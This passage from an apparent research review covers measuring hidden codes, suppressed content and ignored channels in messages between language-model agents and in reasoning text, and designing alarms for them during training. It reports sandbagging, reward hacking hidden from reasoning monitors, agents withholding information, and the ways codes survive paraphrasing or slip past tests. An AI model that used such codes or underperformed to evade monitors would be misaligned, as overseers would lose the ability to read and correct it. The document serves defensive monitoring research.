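The last row shows that suppression leaves the gap at zero, so a monitor has to track the worker's gain as well. Pragmatic drift, an earlier comparison of the same kind, used only the readers' success rates when they had the message. The gap also accounts for what each reader could have done without it.

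### Tests with known codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure mainly on reasoning text that a single model both wrote and received. They thought current models' ability to hide information was undeveloped, so they supplied the codes themselves. In most tests, each model had to answer immediately, first from the question alone and then with the reasoning text added.

The simplest test used a cipher to encode a growing share of the words. The receiver, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was always given the original text, while a second copy of the model was given the encoded version. The normalised gap was about 0 with no encoding and 1 when every word was encoded. With half the words encoded, it was 0.20 for tracking coin flips, 0.41 for school arithmetic and 0.55 for harder multiple-choice questions.

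In the second test, reinforcement learning taught models to track coin flips using codewords for heads and tails. The prompt supplied the codewords, and the reward penalised the plain words. One model used four codewords, another used two of those four, and a third used none. The four-codeword model gained 52 points from its own text. The two-codeword model gained 37 points from the same text, so the normalised gap was

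$$1-\frac{0.37}{0.52}\approx 0.29$$

The gap was 0.92 when the reader was the model that knew no codewords, and about 0 when the reader was an identical copy of the receiver. The gap was 0.70 when the receiver was the two-codeword model and the reader knew no codewords. In that case, as in the one with a gap of 0.29, the reader lacked two codewords that the receiver knew, so counting unfamiliar words would not have predicted the result.

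In a third test, the researchers varied the amount of training, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on between 2,000 and 6,000 examples to write its reasoning in a cipher. The readers then had to extract a secret from the encoded text.

| Training examples | Receiver's gain | Ordinary GPT-4.1's gain | Normalised gap | GPT-5's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.7 points | 52.3 points | −0.11 | 32.5 points | 0.32 |
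| 3,000 | 81.4 points | 73.6 points | 0.10 | 42.1 points | 0.48 |
| 4,000 | 88.5 points | 81.5 points | 0.08 | 44.5 points | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 86.7 points | 77.7 points | 0.10 | 30.3 points | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 23.5 points | 18.8 points | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 |

The normalised gap rose overall with more training, but the last row is weak evidence that the code had become more effective. Between 5,000 and 6,000 examples, the receiver's own gain fell by almost three-quarters and the plain gap to GPT-5 fell from 56.3 points to 23.5, while the normalised gap rose to its maximum. The published rates in that row are also consistent with a test of only 17 cases. Each row comes from a separately trained model, so the table doesn't follow a single run through its checkpoints.

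Readers could close part of the gap by thinking for longer. In a further test, the researchers made two Qwen models keep reasoning about text with two codewords until they had used a set number of tokens. The models worked out what the codewords meant more often when that number was larger.

The last test used a cue that any capable reader could follow. A model learned to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its own summary. The correct decision depended on the applicant's nationality, but the reward penalised any mention of it, so the model conveyed the decision through the summary's tone. With the summary, both the trained model and its untrained version predicted 88% of decisions. The untrained version did worse without the summary, so it gained about 22 points from it, while the trained one gained 11. The normalised gap was therefore −1, which correctly gives no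 sign of a private code.

This could have changed with more training. Anwar and colleagues note that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a similar task for much longer. That model first used a public cue like this one and later switched to a private code that produced a positive gap.

### Choosing the outside reader

Comparing the receiver with a weaker outside reader can miss a real code. On school arithmetic, unencoded text raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter reader by 78 points and that of the 14-billion-parameter receiver by 59. The smaller model had more to gain because it answered only 15% of questions correctly without the text, compared with 32% for the larger one. The receiver's gain minus the reader's therefore started at −19 points, and it stayed negative even when the cipher covered a quarter of the words.

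A weak reader can also make an open message look like a code. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the message is the true answer, 0 or 1, plus random noise. A receiver that picks the nearer number is right 69% of the time, while a reader that can only answer 1 is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points, although nothing in the message is hidden.

More capable readers don't always do better. GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when given the cipher, even if the prompt presented the task as decoding. The researchers suspect that its safety training made it less likely to process enciphered text. Ordinary GPT-4.1 extracted much more, possibly because it came from the same model family as the receiver.

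An unfamiliar style can also lower the reader's accuracy. In another set of loan summaries, the reader was right 48% of the time on summaries with unfamiliar formatting, compared with 68% on ordinary ones. When it first rewrote the unfamiliar summaries in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65%. Part of the original gap therefore arose because the first test underestimated what the reader could do.

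For a team in training, the outside reader can be a frozen copy of the receiver from before the run. But the receiver may get better at the task while the copy stays the same, which could widen the gap between what the two get from a message even if every message is in plain English. Researchers can check for this by also giving both models plain messages saved from early in the run, since a gap on those messages can't come from a code that the sender adopted later.

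Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing readers of different abilities, since a gap that persists with very capable readers is better evidence of hidden content. Such a gap still doesn't show that the sender meant to hide anything. If the aim is to keep messages readable to people, the fixed reader could be a person or a model with roughly human understanding.

### What a gap of zero can miss

The gap between the receiver and an outside reader depends on what they are asked. In one test, a cipher changed every word of some arithmetic solutions but left the numerals alone. The gap was only 0.7 points when they were asked for the answer to the problem, because an outside reader could still follow the numbers. It was 45 points when they were asked whether the text mentioned being under evaluation.

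Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of questions, some hidden message produces a gap only on questions outside the list. Adding questions still helps, because it can only reduce the set of messages that the tests miss.

A second theorem concerns context missing from the test. Suppose a target is in either the north or the south room, and a lamp is red or green at random. The scout and worker have agreed that "yes" means north when the lamp is red and south when it is green. If researchers run the test without showing the lamp, "yes" helps neither the worker nor the outside reader, so the measured gap between them is zero. In a real rollout, the worker sees the lamp and always finds the target. The test therefore has to give the receiver everything it would have in a real rollout.

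The gap also misses content that the receiver stores and uses only after the test ends. A receiver could also deliberately do badly on the test, which would reduce its measured gain. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is hard to do well, because the receiver would have to match the performance of a reader whose identity it doesn't know. Reading the receiver's reasoning might not expose the attempt. Anthropic describes its Mythos 5.1 model as among the most capable it has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning, although Anthropic's monitoring found no deliberate underperformance.

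In principle, one can easily extend the measure to teams by treating the sender and receiver as separate models. The experiments did not apply this extension to agents that had learned to communicate through a shared task. Such agents may also use live tools, which would make it harder to score a decision without carrying it out.

### Paraphrasing and retraining

Anthropic has used a different test for encoded reasoning. Researchers collect reasoning text from a model trained by reinforcement learning and have another model paraphrase it. They then train one copy of the original base model on the unaltered text and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on paraphrases performs worse, the exact wording may have carried information that the paraphrases lost.

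Roger introduced this test in *Do Reasoning Models Use Their Scratchpad Like We Do?* (2025), using 10,000 correct solutions to maths problems from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two retrained copies had very similar accuracy. In the discussion of the post, Roger estimated that paraphrasing had broken at least a fifth of any link between the form of the text and its content. If so, encoding could account for at most about 7 points of accuracy, compared with more than 50 points for written reasoning as a whole. The 7-point figure implies a difference of about 1.4 points between the two copies. Roger would be very concerned by a difference of 5 points in a newer model.

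Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports the same test on 11,000 maths transcripts. The two copies again scored about the same on problems from the AIME 2025 competition. Anthropic concluded that people could probably understand most of the information the model used in its mathematical reasoning. Because of the cost, it tested a late snapshot instead of the final model, reasoning that a code would emerge gradually. The later card for Mythos 5, the model with denser reasoning, has a section on monitoring its reasoning but lists no separate section on ruling out encoded content.

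The test can give a false negative if the code survives paraphrasing. Suppose a paraphraser turns the scout's "east" into "the room on the east side". The worker can still shift it back to north, and a newly trained worker could learn the same shift. Paraphrasing preserves a message's stated meaning, so it can't remove a code in which the stated meaning is false. The test can also give a false positive if the paraphraser damages ordinary content, because the second copy may then do worse even though nothing was encoded.

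Anwar and colleagues used loan summaries to demonstrate both problems. They trained a model to convey the applicant's nationality through one of six cues, two each in the formatting, the wording and the meaning. They tested two paraphrasers, a light one adapted from Roger's and a heavy one designed to disrupt every possible cue. Before paraphrasing, the trained model decided every case correctly, while an honest reading of the finances would be right about 70% of the time.

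| Where the cue was | Accuracy after light paraphrasing | Accuracy after heavy paraphrasing | Steganographic gap before paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% | 52 and 34 points |
| Wording | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% | 28 and 27 points |
| Meaning | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% | 48 and 28 points |

The light paraphraser removed only one of the six cues. The heavy one disrupted the cues in formatting and wording, but it damaged relevant content in 16% of the summaries the researchers checked. In some cases it overstated expenses twelvefold by relabeling annual amounts as monthly.

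These results concern only the paraphrasing step, because the researchers didn't retrain new models on the paraphrases. They also planted the cues, and a code that arises on its own may be less robust. Mathematical reasoning may also offer fewer ways to hide information in meaning than a loan summary does. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would on real reasoning text. The steganographic gap was positive for all six cues, though the researchers knew which question to ask and had trained the reader on 1,500 ordinary summaries.

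### Training to close the gap

A gap can close because the outside reader gains more from the message or because the receiver gains less. Anwar and colleagues wanted the outside reader to gain more without the receiver gaining less, so they trained a small model to paraphrase the four-codeword text with two main terms in its reward. One favoured a smaller gap, and the other penalised paraphrases that turned the receiver's correct answer into a wrong one. They trained a second paraphraser in the same way but without the gap term.

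| Text | Receiver's gain | Outside reader's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.2 points | 3.5 points | 0.93 |
| Paraphraser trained only to preserve answers | 51.2 points | 4.5 points | 0.91 |
| Paraphraser also trained to reduce the gap | 51.1 points | 48.0 points | 0.06 |

Reducing the gap made the text useful to the reader with almost no loss to the receiver. A team could place a paraphraser like this between its agents, so that the receiver acts on the same readable version that an overseer sees. But the same reader supplied the reward and measured the result, so another reader might find the new text harder to follow.

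Putting the gap into the agents' own reward would be riskier, and this experiment did not test it. A scout that always says "north" has a gap of zero, so a penalty on the gap alone would favour messages that carry no information. The task reward would normally discourage this, but not if the worker could learn the room from a shared file. Agents might also keep the gap small on the questions used in the reward while hiding other content. At least one reader and some questions should therefore be kept out of training. In the picture game, the fixed listener became a less accurate check once it supplied the reward.

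Anwar and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could reward a larger gap to make a model harder to monitor. They describe an alternative way to keep text readable that doesn't involve calculating the gap. In tandem training, which West and colleagues (2025) developed for reasoning text, a frozen weaker model writes some of the tokens in each rollout, so the stronger model does well only if the weaker one can continue from what it has written. The stronger model became less accurate with this training but still did better than the weaker model.

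## Which measurements move first when messages start to lose or hide content?

A fault in a message channel may begin in only a few kinds of task. A measure gives early warning if it detects the fault while the fault is still small and not yet visible in the reward.

### What a small fault does to each measure

Suppose the scout and worker handle ten kinds of task equally often, and a fault develops in one kind. For those tasks, the scout always says "north" (suppression), the pair shifts every name one room clockwise (encoding), or the worker ignores the message and guesses. In the other nine kinds, the scout is still right 85% of the time and the worker follows it. Every average therefore moves a tenth of the way from its healthy value to its value under a complete fault. Under suppression, for example, mutual information falls from 1.15 bits to $0.9\times 1.15\approx 1.04$ bits.

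The table gives the predictions. A dagger marks an entry whose direction matches published experiments, mostly on small agents or single models.

| Measure | Healthy | Suppression | Encoding | Ignored channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 85% | 79% | 85% † | 79% |
| Mutual information, scored by the sender | 1.15 bits | 1.04 bits † | 1.15 bits | 1.15 bits † |
| The same, scored by an outside model that reads literally | 1.15 bits | 0.91 bits | 0.83 bits | 1.15 bits |
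| Success lost after a message swap within one kind of task | 60 points | 54 points | 60 points † | 54 points |
| CIC with equal weights | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.8 bits † |
| Frozen reader's accuracy | 85% | 79% | 77% † | 85% |
| Retrained probe's accuracy | 85% | 79% | 85% | 85% |
| Steganographic gap | 0 | 0 | 6 points † | −6 points |
| Fluency under a fixed language model | −2 bits | −2 bits | −2 bits † | −2 bits |

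In the picture and translation games, trained partners kept succeeding while outside readers could no longer follow their messages, even though some were fluent sentences. Lowe and colleagues' small agents kept sending signals that their partners ignored. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* found a large swap effect on a latent channel, which no person can read. The steganographic gap grew when Anwar and colleagues trained models on a cipher. None of these experiments compared when different measures began to move.

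Identifying the fault requires a combination of rows. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a similar approach for reasoning text, with five conditions in a chain and one indicator for each. If several indicators show a problem, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. For messages, a fall in the sender's own score points to the scout, and a fall in equal-weight CIC alone points to the worker.

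Which measure shows a change first also depends on how noisy each one is. With 400 rollouts, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for task success and 0.07 bits for mutual information. In this example, suppression in one kind of task lowers task success by 3.4 standard errors and mutual information by only 1.6, so the change is easier to detect in task success.

Information measures are better than reward at detecting lost content when something else, such as a shared file, keeps the reward up, or when the reward never depended on the content, as with the fire in the target's room. Content that doesn't affect the reward will probably disappear first, so a monitor should test whether messages still convey some facts that matter to an overseer but not to the task.

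### Reasoning that stops depending on the problem

*RAGEN-2* (April 2026) provides the best evidence that an information measure can fall before the reward does. Wang and colleagues trained single agents on puzzles, mathematics, web shopping and other tasks, and measured how much each agent's reasoning text depended on the problem. They did not measure messages between agents.

Developers often monitor training by the entropy $H(Z\mid X)$, which measures how varied the agent's reasoning texts $Z$ are for a single problem $X$. An agent that ignores the problem and picks at random from 16 stock plans has 4 bits of this entropy but no mutual information between $X$ and $Z$. Wang and colleagues call this template collapse.

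In Wang and colleagues' main runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters trained for up to 400 iterations, with 128 rollouts per iteration. Without any countermeasure, retrieval accuracy fell early while entropy stayed high, and task success fell later. They describe the decline in information as coming "significantly before" the decline in performance, but they give no number of steps, so neither the size of the lead nor how it would vary between tasks is established.

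Across runs with different training settings, the best mutual-information proxy had a rank correlation of +0.39 with final task success. The entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14, so higher entropy, if anything, went with slightly lower success. Checking that outputs had the required format didn't help either, since some runs had nearly perfect format but low mutual information.

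A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in ranks, and some results go the other way. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, one method of selecting rollouts raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the proxy fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In a separate comparison of filtering settings, the run with the highest proxy (0.91) had the lowest peak success (16%), and the run with the lowest proxy (0.36) had the highest (45%). The rank correlation across all 12 distinct settings in that comparison works out to about −0.16. Twelve settings are too few to contradict the main result, but they show that a proxy's level is a poor way to compare runs; a fall within one run is more informative.

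### Weak rewards and constant penalties

Wang and colleagues explain template collapse by a weak training signal. For each problem, the agent makes several attempts, and training favours those that score above the average. If all the attempts earn the same reward, there is nothing to favour. They proved that the strength of the task's push on the weights, $g_{\text{task}}$, has a limit set by the variance of the reward:

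$$\lVert g_{\text{task}}(x)\rVert\le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}$$

Other parts of the training objective, including a penalty for moving away from the original model and a bonus for varied text, still affect the model when reward variance is low. Wang and colleagues sorted problems into six groups by reward variance and found that the task's contribution to the update grew with variance, while the contribution from these regularisation terms stayed flat. Regularisation therefore dominates the update on problems with little variance. In this account, it gradually erases the differences between the texts for different problems.

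To test the role of reward variance, they trained four agents on Sokoban, each on a different quarter of the problems in every batch:

| Problems used for training | Variance of reward | Task success | Information proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

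The proxy fell at every step, while success fell mainly between the second and third quarters. In another test, adding randomness to the environment also lowered the proxy. Dropping low-variance problems from each update usually helped. With one common training algorithm, it raised peak success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%.

The evidence that regularisation plays a role is weaker. The penalty for diverging from the original model compares the trained and original models on the same problem, so it should preserve whatever dependence on the problem the original had. In the supplementary results, information stayed fairly steady in runs that used this penalty or the entropy bonus as a countermeasure, which is evidence against the idea that these terms erase it. Weak reward could leave information unprotected even if regularisation is not the main cause of the loss.

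The effect of a partial collapse on mutual information is clearer. If a share $\alpha$ of the texts comes from one template used for every problem, the mutual information is at most $1-\alpha$ times its former value. For a scout that says "north" regardless of what it sees in a random 10% of rollouts, the limit is 1.04 bits. The actual value is 0.96 bits, because real reports of "north" also become less reliable.

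If the same mechanism operates in teams, the risk may grow as the teams improve. A team that succeeds in every attempt at a task gets no signal from it, even if some of its messages were more informative than others. In *RAGEN-2*, the number of problems with zero reward variance rose as the agent learned. A rising share of zero-variance tasks could therefore warn of suppression before any message changes, but the project did not test this on messages. Wang and colleagues leave open how template collapse would spread among several agents.

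### A million messages over 200 updates

*s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) followed the messages of language-model teams throughout training. In one task, four copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter model each held a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeded if any copy submitted all four numbers in order. The researchers used fixed rules to check whether each of about a million messages stated the sender's number. They did not estimate mutual information or swap messages.

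One set of teams earned a shared reward. In another, each agent earned a reward only for its own correct answer:

| | Early in training | Shared reward, late | Individual reward, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on new problems | 1.6% | 93.2% | 12.5% |
| Messages that state the sender's number | 71% | 90% | 64% |
| Agents that read messages before first sending one | 20% | 0.4% | 48% |
| Failed teams in which some agent never sent a message | 53% | 13% | 74% |

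When language models in a team were rewarded individually, they increasingly waited for the others' numbers and withheld their own. Success rose almost eightfold during this suppression, so an alarm on the reward would not have gone off.

The incentive to stay silent was visible early in training. In the last 50 updates, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the others, but their teams succeeded about 6 points less often than other teams on the same problem. A smaller gap of the same kind already existed in the first 50 updates, so comparing the rewards of silent and talkative agents could give warning before silence spreads.

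The agents' reasoning showed little sign of a plan to withhold information. Agents that never sent a message mentioned reward or credit in their reasoning in only 1% of turns. Timing seems to have mattered more. Late in training, 54% of agents that were interrupted by a teammate's message during their first turn never sent their own number, compared with 16% of other agents.

The results also show that an average over sent messages misses most of the suppression. The share of sent messages that included the sender's number fell only from 71% to 64%, while the share of teams whose least active agent sent nothing rose from 55% to 85%. Counting silence as a message that is the same whatever the agent's number would include this increase in silence.

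The fixed rules, like any frozen reader, would have recorded numbers written in a private code as missing. The study also covers only small models, with one training run for each reward.

### When the listener weakens first

Training can also weaken one agent's influence on the rest of a team. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studied a pair in which one agent plans and the other reasons through the steps. The reasoning agent often wrote blanks. The researchers measured influence by blocking later text from attending to a given step and recording how much the predictions changed. After joint training, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner, and less than it had before training. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems fell only from 75.0% to 74.4%, a loss of three problems. The study compared only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show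 when the influence fell.

A receiver that makes poor use of messages can also remove the sender's reason to make them informative. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) studied single agents that ask questions before giving an answer. Reward rose during training, but the informativeness of the questions levelled off or declined. When the answers were tracked poorly, informative questions earned little more reward than uninformative ones. The link between informativeness and reward was much stronger when something better than the agent's own reasoning tracked the answers.

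By analogy, a worker that makes poor use of reports gives its scout little reason to write good ones, so CIC should fall before mutual information does. This prediction rests on single-agent evidence, and it would be wrong if the scout stopped reporting for its own reasons, as in the number task with individual rewards.

Some training methods already compute a quantity that could track whether agents use the messages they receive. *Mosaic* (2026) calculates how much a subagent's report raises the main agent's probability of the correct answer. Plotting this increase over training would show whether reports still help the main agent, at least on tasks with a known answer.

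### Changes over a model's development

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks at longer stages of development, again in single models. It tracks two indirect signs that reasoning text is becoming harder to monitor. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, which improves as the base model gets better at predicting text and with some architecture changes. The second is how well a model can control what its reasoning text shows, which reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

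In March 2026, OpenAI reported a different pattern for the second sign. In two families of open-weight models, control over the reasoning text fell quickly with more post-training. The effect of reinforcement learning evidently varies between models or training methods, so a team should measure it in its own run. The UK's AI Security Institute has also seen the broader trend in pre-release tests, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

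*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small training run that put pressure on the model's visible reasoning. During the run, signs of reward hacking, meaning solutions that exploit the scoring rule, rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. If the researchers had counted only suspicious words, and not also measured the hacking itself, they would have missed the suppression and could have concluded that the problem was going away.

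### Falls that don't mean trouble

A change in the mix of tasks can lower the average information per message even if the agents communicate the same way as before. Suppose messages carry 2 bits on hard tasks and 1 bit on easy ones. If the share of hard tasks drops from 50% to 20%, the average falls from 1.5 bits to 1.2. Training often changes the mix, especially when developers filter tasks or make them harder over time.

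The usual control is a fixed set of test tasks that every checkpoint attempts. This isn't always enough for agents that take many steps. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) points out that two checkpoints given the same task can create different histories, so the researcher scores them from different situations. To compare their messages, researchers can record a set of situations early in the run and ask each later checkpoint to write the next message in each one. They still need complete rollouts to find out which situations the current agents reach.

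Shorter messages are another common false alarm, so a change in length is best treated as a reason to look at the content. In the number task with a shared reward, messages shrank from 56 characters to 41, and the share that used one of the five most common templates rose from 29% to 95%. The templates left a space for the number, so the messages were better reports than before. Reasoning text also shortened in all eight training runs that Wang and colleagues plotted, including a Sokoban run with the filtering that protected its information. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found no significant correlation between changes in the length of reasoning and changes in how well a monitor could use it, but those changes came from how many times a model repeated its internal computation, not from training.

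Even a real loss of information can be harmless to the task. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) notes that two ways of signalling can differ greatly in mutual information and still have the same payoff. If the north and east rooms share one door, and the south and west rooms share another, the worker may need to know only the door. A scout that starts naming doors instead of rooms cuts its message from 2 bits to 1, and the worker does just as well. An overseer can no longer learn the room from the message, so whether the drop is a false alarm depends on what the measurement is for.

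Agents may also stop talking because they no longer need to. As with latent channels, the control is to use tasks that the receiver can't solve without the message. The number task is another example, since an agent that has heard from nobody would guess the other three numbers correctly about once in 160,000 attempts. But such tasks can give a late warning, because agents may keep communicating well when success depends on it, long after they have stopped reporting things that are merely useful. A test set should therefore also include tasks where the message is useful but not required.

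The scoring model can cause a false alarm too. *RAGEN-2* used the model being trained to score its own texts, so each new checkpoint changed both the texts and the scorer. Suppose the score falls from 1.15 bits to 0.95. If the new scorer also gives 0.95 to the messages saved from the first checkpoint, the change in scorer caused the fall. If it still gives them 1.15, the messages have changed. Scoring with a frozen reader avoids this problem, but it can't replace the sender's own score, which still registers encoded content.

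Some test items are too noisy to show anything. OpenAI's release of monitoring tests includes a filter to remove them. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the filter as making estimates from interventions more robust. The method is cross-fit, meaning that it uses one part of the data to choose which items to keep and another part to compute the estimate. Using the same data for both would favour items that looked good by luck.

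### Setting an alarm

Even with these controls, every reading has some noise, and somebody has to decide how large a fall is worth investigating. A cumulative-sum alarm, which comes from quality control in factories, adds up small shortfalls over time. At each checkpoint $t$ it updates a running sum:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\frac{\mu-x_t}{\sigma}-k\right)$$

$x_t$ is the reading, $\mu$ is its healthy average, $\sigma$ is its usual noise, and $k$ is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from building up. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$.

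In this invented example, researchers measure mutual information at each checkpoint with 160 rollouts. Readings for a healthy scout are around 1.15 bits, with noise of 0.115 bits. From checkpoint 5 on, the scout always sends "north" in one kind of task out of ten, which lowers the true value to about 1.04 bits, a drop about as large as the noise. The allowance is $k=0.5$.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
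|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (bits) | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.48 | 3.89 | 4.26 |

With $h=4$ the alarm goes off at checkpoint 12, on the eighth faulty reading. With $h=3$ it would have gone off one checkpoint earlier. The choice of threshold trades delay against false alarms. These are approximate averages for independent, normally distributed noise:

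| Threshold $h$ | Healthy checkpoints before a false alarm | Checkpoints needed to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 340 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 930 | 10.4 |

Each extra unit of threshold makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds two checkpoints of delay. A simpler alarm based on one reading at a time would need a limit of about 0.83 bits to have one false alarm in 340 checkpoints. None of the readings above is that low, and this alarm would take about 25 checkpoints on average to detect the fault. If the information collapsed completely to 0 bits, both alarms would usually go off immediately.

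More rollouts also help. Quadrupling the number per checkpoint halves the noise, so a suitably adjusted alarm would detect the fault in about 3 checkpoints with the same rate of false alarms. Watching more measures increases false alarms. Ten independent measures, each with $h=4$, would together produce one about every 34 checkpoints.

The healthy average is hard to define when agents are still learning. In *Mutual Information Tracks Policy Coherence in Reinforcement Learning*, Reid, Hafez and Nazeri (2025) trained a small simulated robot arm, and the mutual information between its state and its actions rose from 0.84 to 2.83 bits. An alarm with a baseline from the first checkpoints would miss a later fall from 2.8 bits to 1.5, because 1.5 is still above that baseline. A moving baseline can miss a slow decline. If the reading falls by 0.01 bits per checkpoint, it stays only about 0.055 bits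 below the average of the previous ten, even after it has lost a full bit. Comparing each reading with both the recent average and the highest earlier level catches both kinds of fall.

To detect faults once training was over, Reid and colleagues also switched from pooling all the data since the start to averaging only the latest 2,000 steps. If 2,000 faulty steps follow 10,000 healthy ones, they make up a sixth of the pooled sample but all of the recent one.

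### Planting a known fault

If an alarm never goes off during a run, either the messages are intact or the alarm isn't sensitive enough to detect a problem. Researchers can't tell which from the run alone, because they don't know whether any messages actually lost or hid content. They can measure the alarm's sensitivity by planting a fault of known kind and size and checking whether the alarm detects it.

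To simulate suppression, researchers can replace the content of a chosen share of messages with neutral text of the same length. To simulate encoding, they can train the sender and receiver to use agreed codewords. To simulate an ignored channel, they can block the receiver's access to some messages. They then increase the share of affected messages from, say, 1% to 50% and record how often the alarm goes off. They measure the false alarm rate on untouched copies of the same run.

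The alarm's detection limit is the smallest fault it reliably detects, and estimating it takes many trials. If the alarm catches 18 of 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The limit also depends on the task, since the same share of enciphered words produced very different steganographic gaps on different tasks in Anwar and colleagues' tests.

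Related studies have introduced faults on purpose. Reid and colleagues added noise to their trained robot arm at step 10,000. Noise in the arm's sensor readings lowered all their information measures, while noise in its movements mainly made the results of its actions less predictable, so the pattern also helped locate the fault. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues checked their tests for reasoning text on models they had trained to obscure their reasoning.

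Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, worked with three kinds of damaged model: one that had learned to compress its reasoning, one trained against a monitor, and one trained on synthetic documents. Rewarding reasoning that was informative about the model's own output made all three easier to monitor. Because the models differ, they are useful for testing alarms, since a measure that detects compression may miss deliberate evasion. A team that adopted this reward could no longer use mutual information as an independent check, as with other measures used in training.

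Planted faults are often simpler than natural ones. A researcher might replace messages abruptly between one checkpoint and the next, whereas in the number task only some agents fell silent, and they did so over many updates. A more realistic test would introduce a cause and let the fault develop during training. For example, researchers could give one branch of a run individual rewards or a heavy penalty on length, then record which measure moves first and how many updates later the reward changes.

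## What does it cost to measure messages throughout a long run?

The time and compute a measurement takes depend mostly on whether it scores text the agents have already written or makes them write more, because a model can score a whole message in one parallel pass but has to write a message one token at a time.

### An example run

This example assumes a run of 700 steps, the length that Bakker and Anwar used. At each step, a scout and a worker attempt each of 64 tasks eight times, for a total of 512 rollouts. In each rollout, the scout reads 1,000 tokens and writes a 200-token message without reasoning privately first. The worker reads 1,000 tokens, including the message, and writes 1,800.

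The unit of cost here is the token pass, which means running one token through a model of the agents' size. He and colleagues put the arithmetic for a model with $N$ parameters at about

$$2N+2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{attn}}$$

operations, where $n_{\text{ctx}}$ is the number of tokens in the context. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, each 3,584 numbers wide, the second term adds only 1.4% at 1,000 tokens of context. It equals the first at about 70,000. For short contexts, counting tokens is therefore accurate enough.

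Generating a rollout takes 4,000 token passes. Training systems then usually run the text through the model again to recompute its log-probabilities, as *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (2026) describes. This takes another 4,000 passes. The weight update takes about three times as much compute as a simple pass over the text, or the equivalent of 12,000 token passes. The total is 20,000 token passes per rollout, 10.24 million per step and 7.2 billion for the run.

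Generating rollouts is only 20% of the arithmetic in this example, but *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites measurements in which it took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each step's time. If it takes 75% of the time here, generating a token takes about 24 times as long as scoring one.

### Prices in training steps

In the formulas below, $c$ is the number of tokens in the scout's input (1,000), $L$ is the number in the message (200) and $w$ is the total number the worker reads and writes (2,800). The last two columns compare each measurement with one training step.

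| Measure | Token passes | Size in the example | Compute, in steps | Time, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under a fixed model, without the input | $nL$ | 512 messages | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| The same, with the input | $n(c+L)$ | 512 messages | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Batch cross-scoring | $P^2G(c+L)$ | 64 inputs, 8 messages each | 3.84 | 1.2 |
| The same, with cached inputs | $Pc+P^2GL$ | 64 inputs, 8 messages each | 0.65 | 0.2 |
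| Probe on message text | $nL$ | 2,000 messages | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Message swap, full audit | $7nw+2n(c+L)$ | 300 attempts | 0.64 | 2.9 |
| Outside reader, with and without the message | $2nw$ | 300 attempts | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase and retrain | $2DL+6Dw+2nw$ | $D=10{,}000$ transcripts, $n=2{,}000$ tests | 17.9 | 11.9 |

Training already produces some of these measurements. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a frozen reference model makes one pass over every generated sequence, which gives the log-likelihood of each message given its input. A fluency score needs a separate pass without the input. That pass also produces the hidden states for a probe, and training a linear probe on them takes almost no compute. Labels cost nothing if the task generator provides the right answer, but they are expensive if people have to supply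 them.

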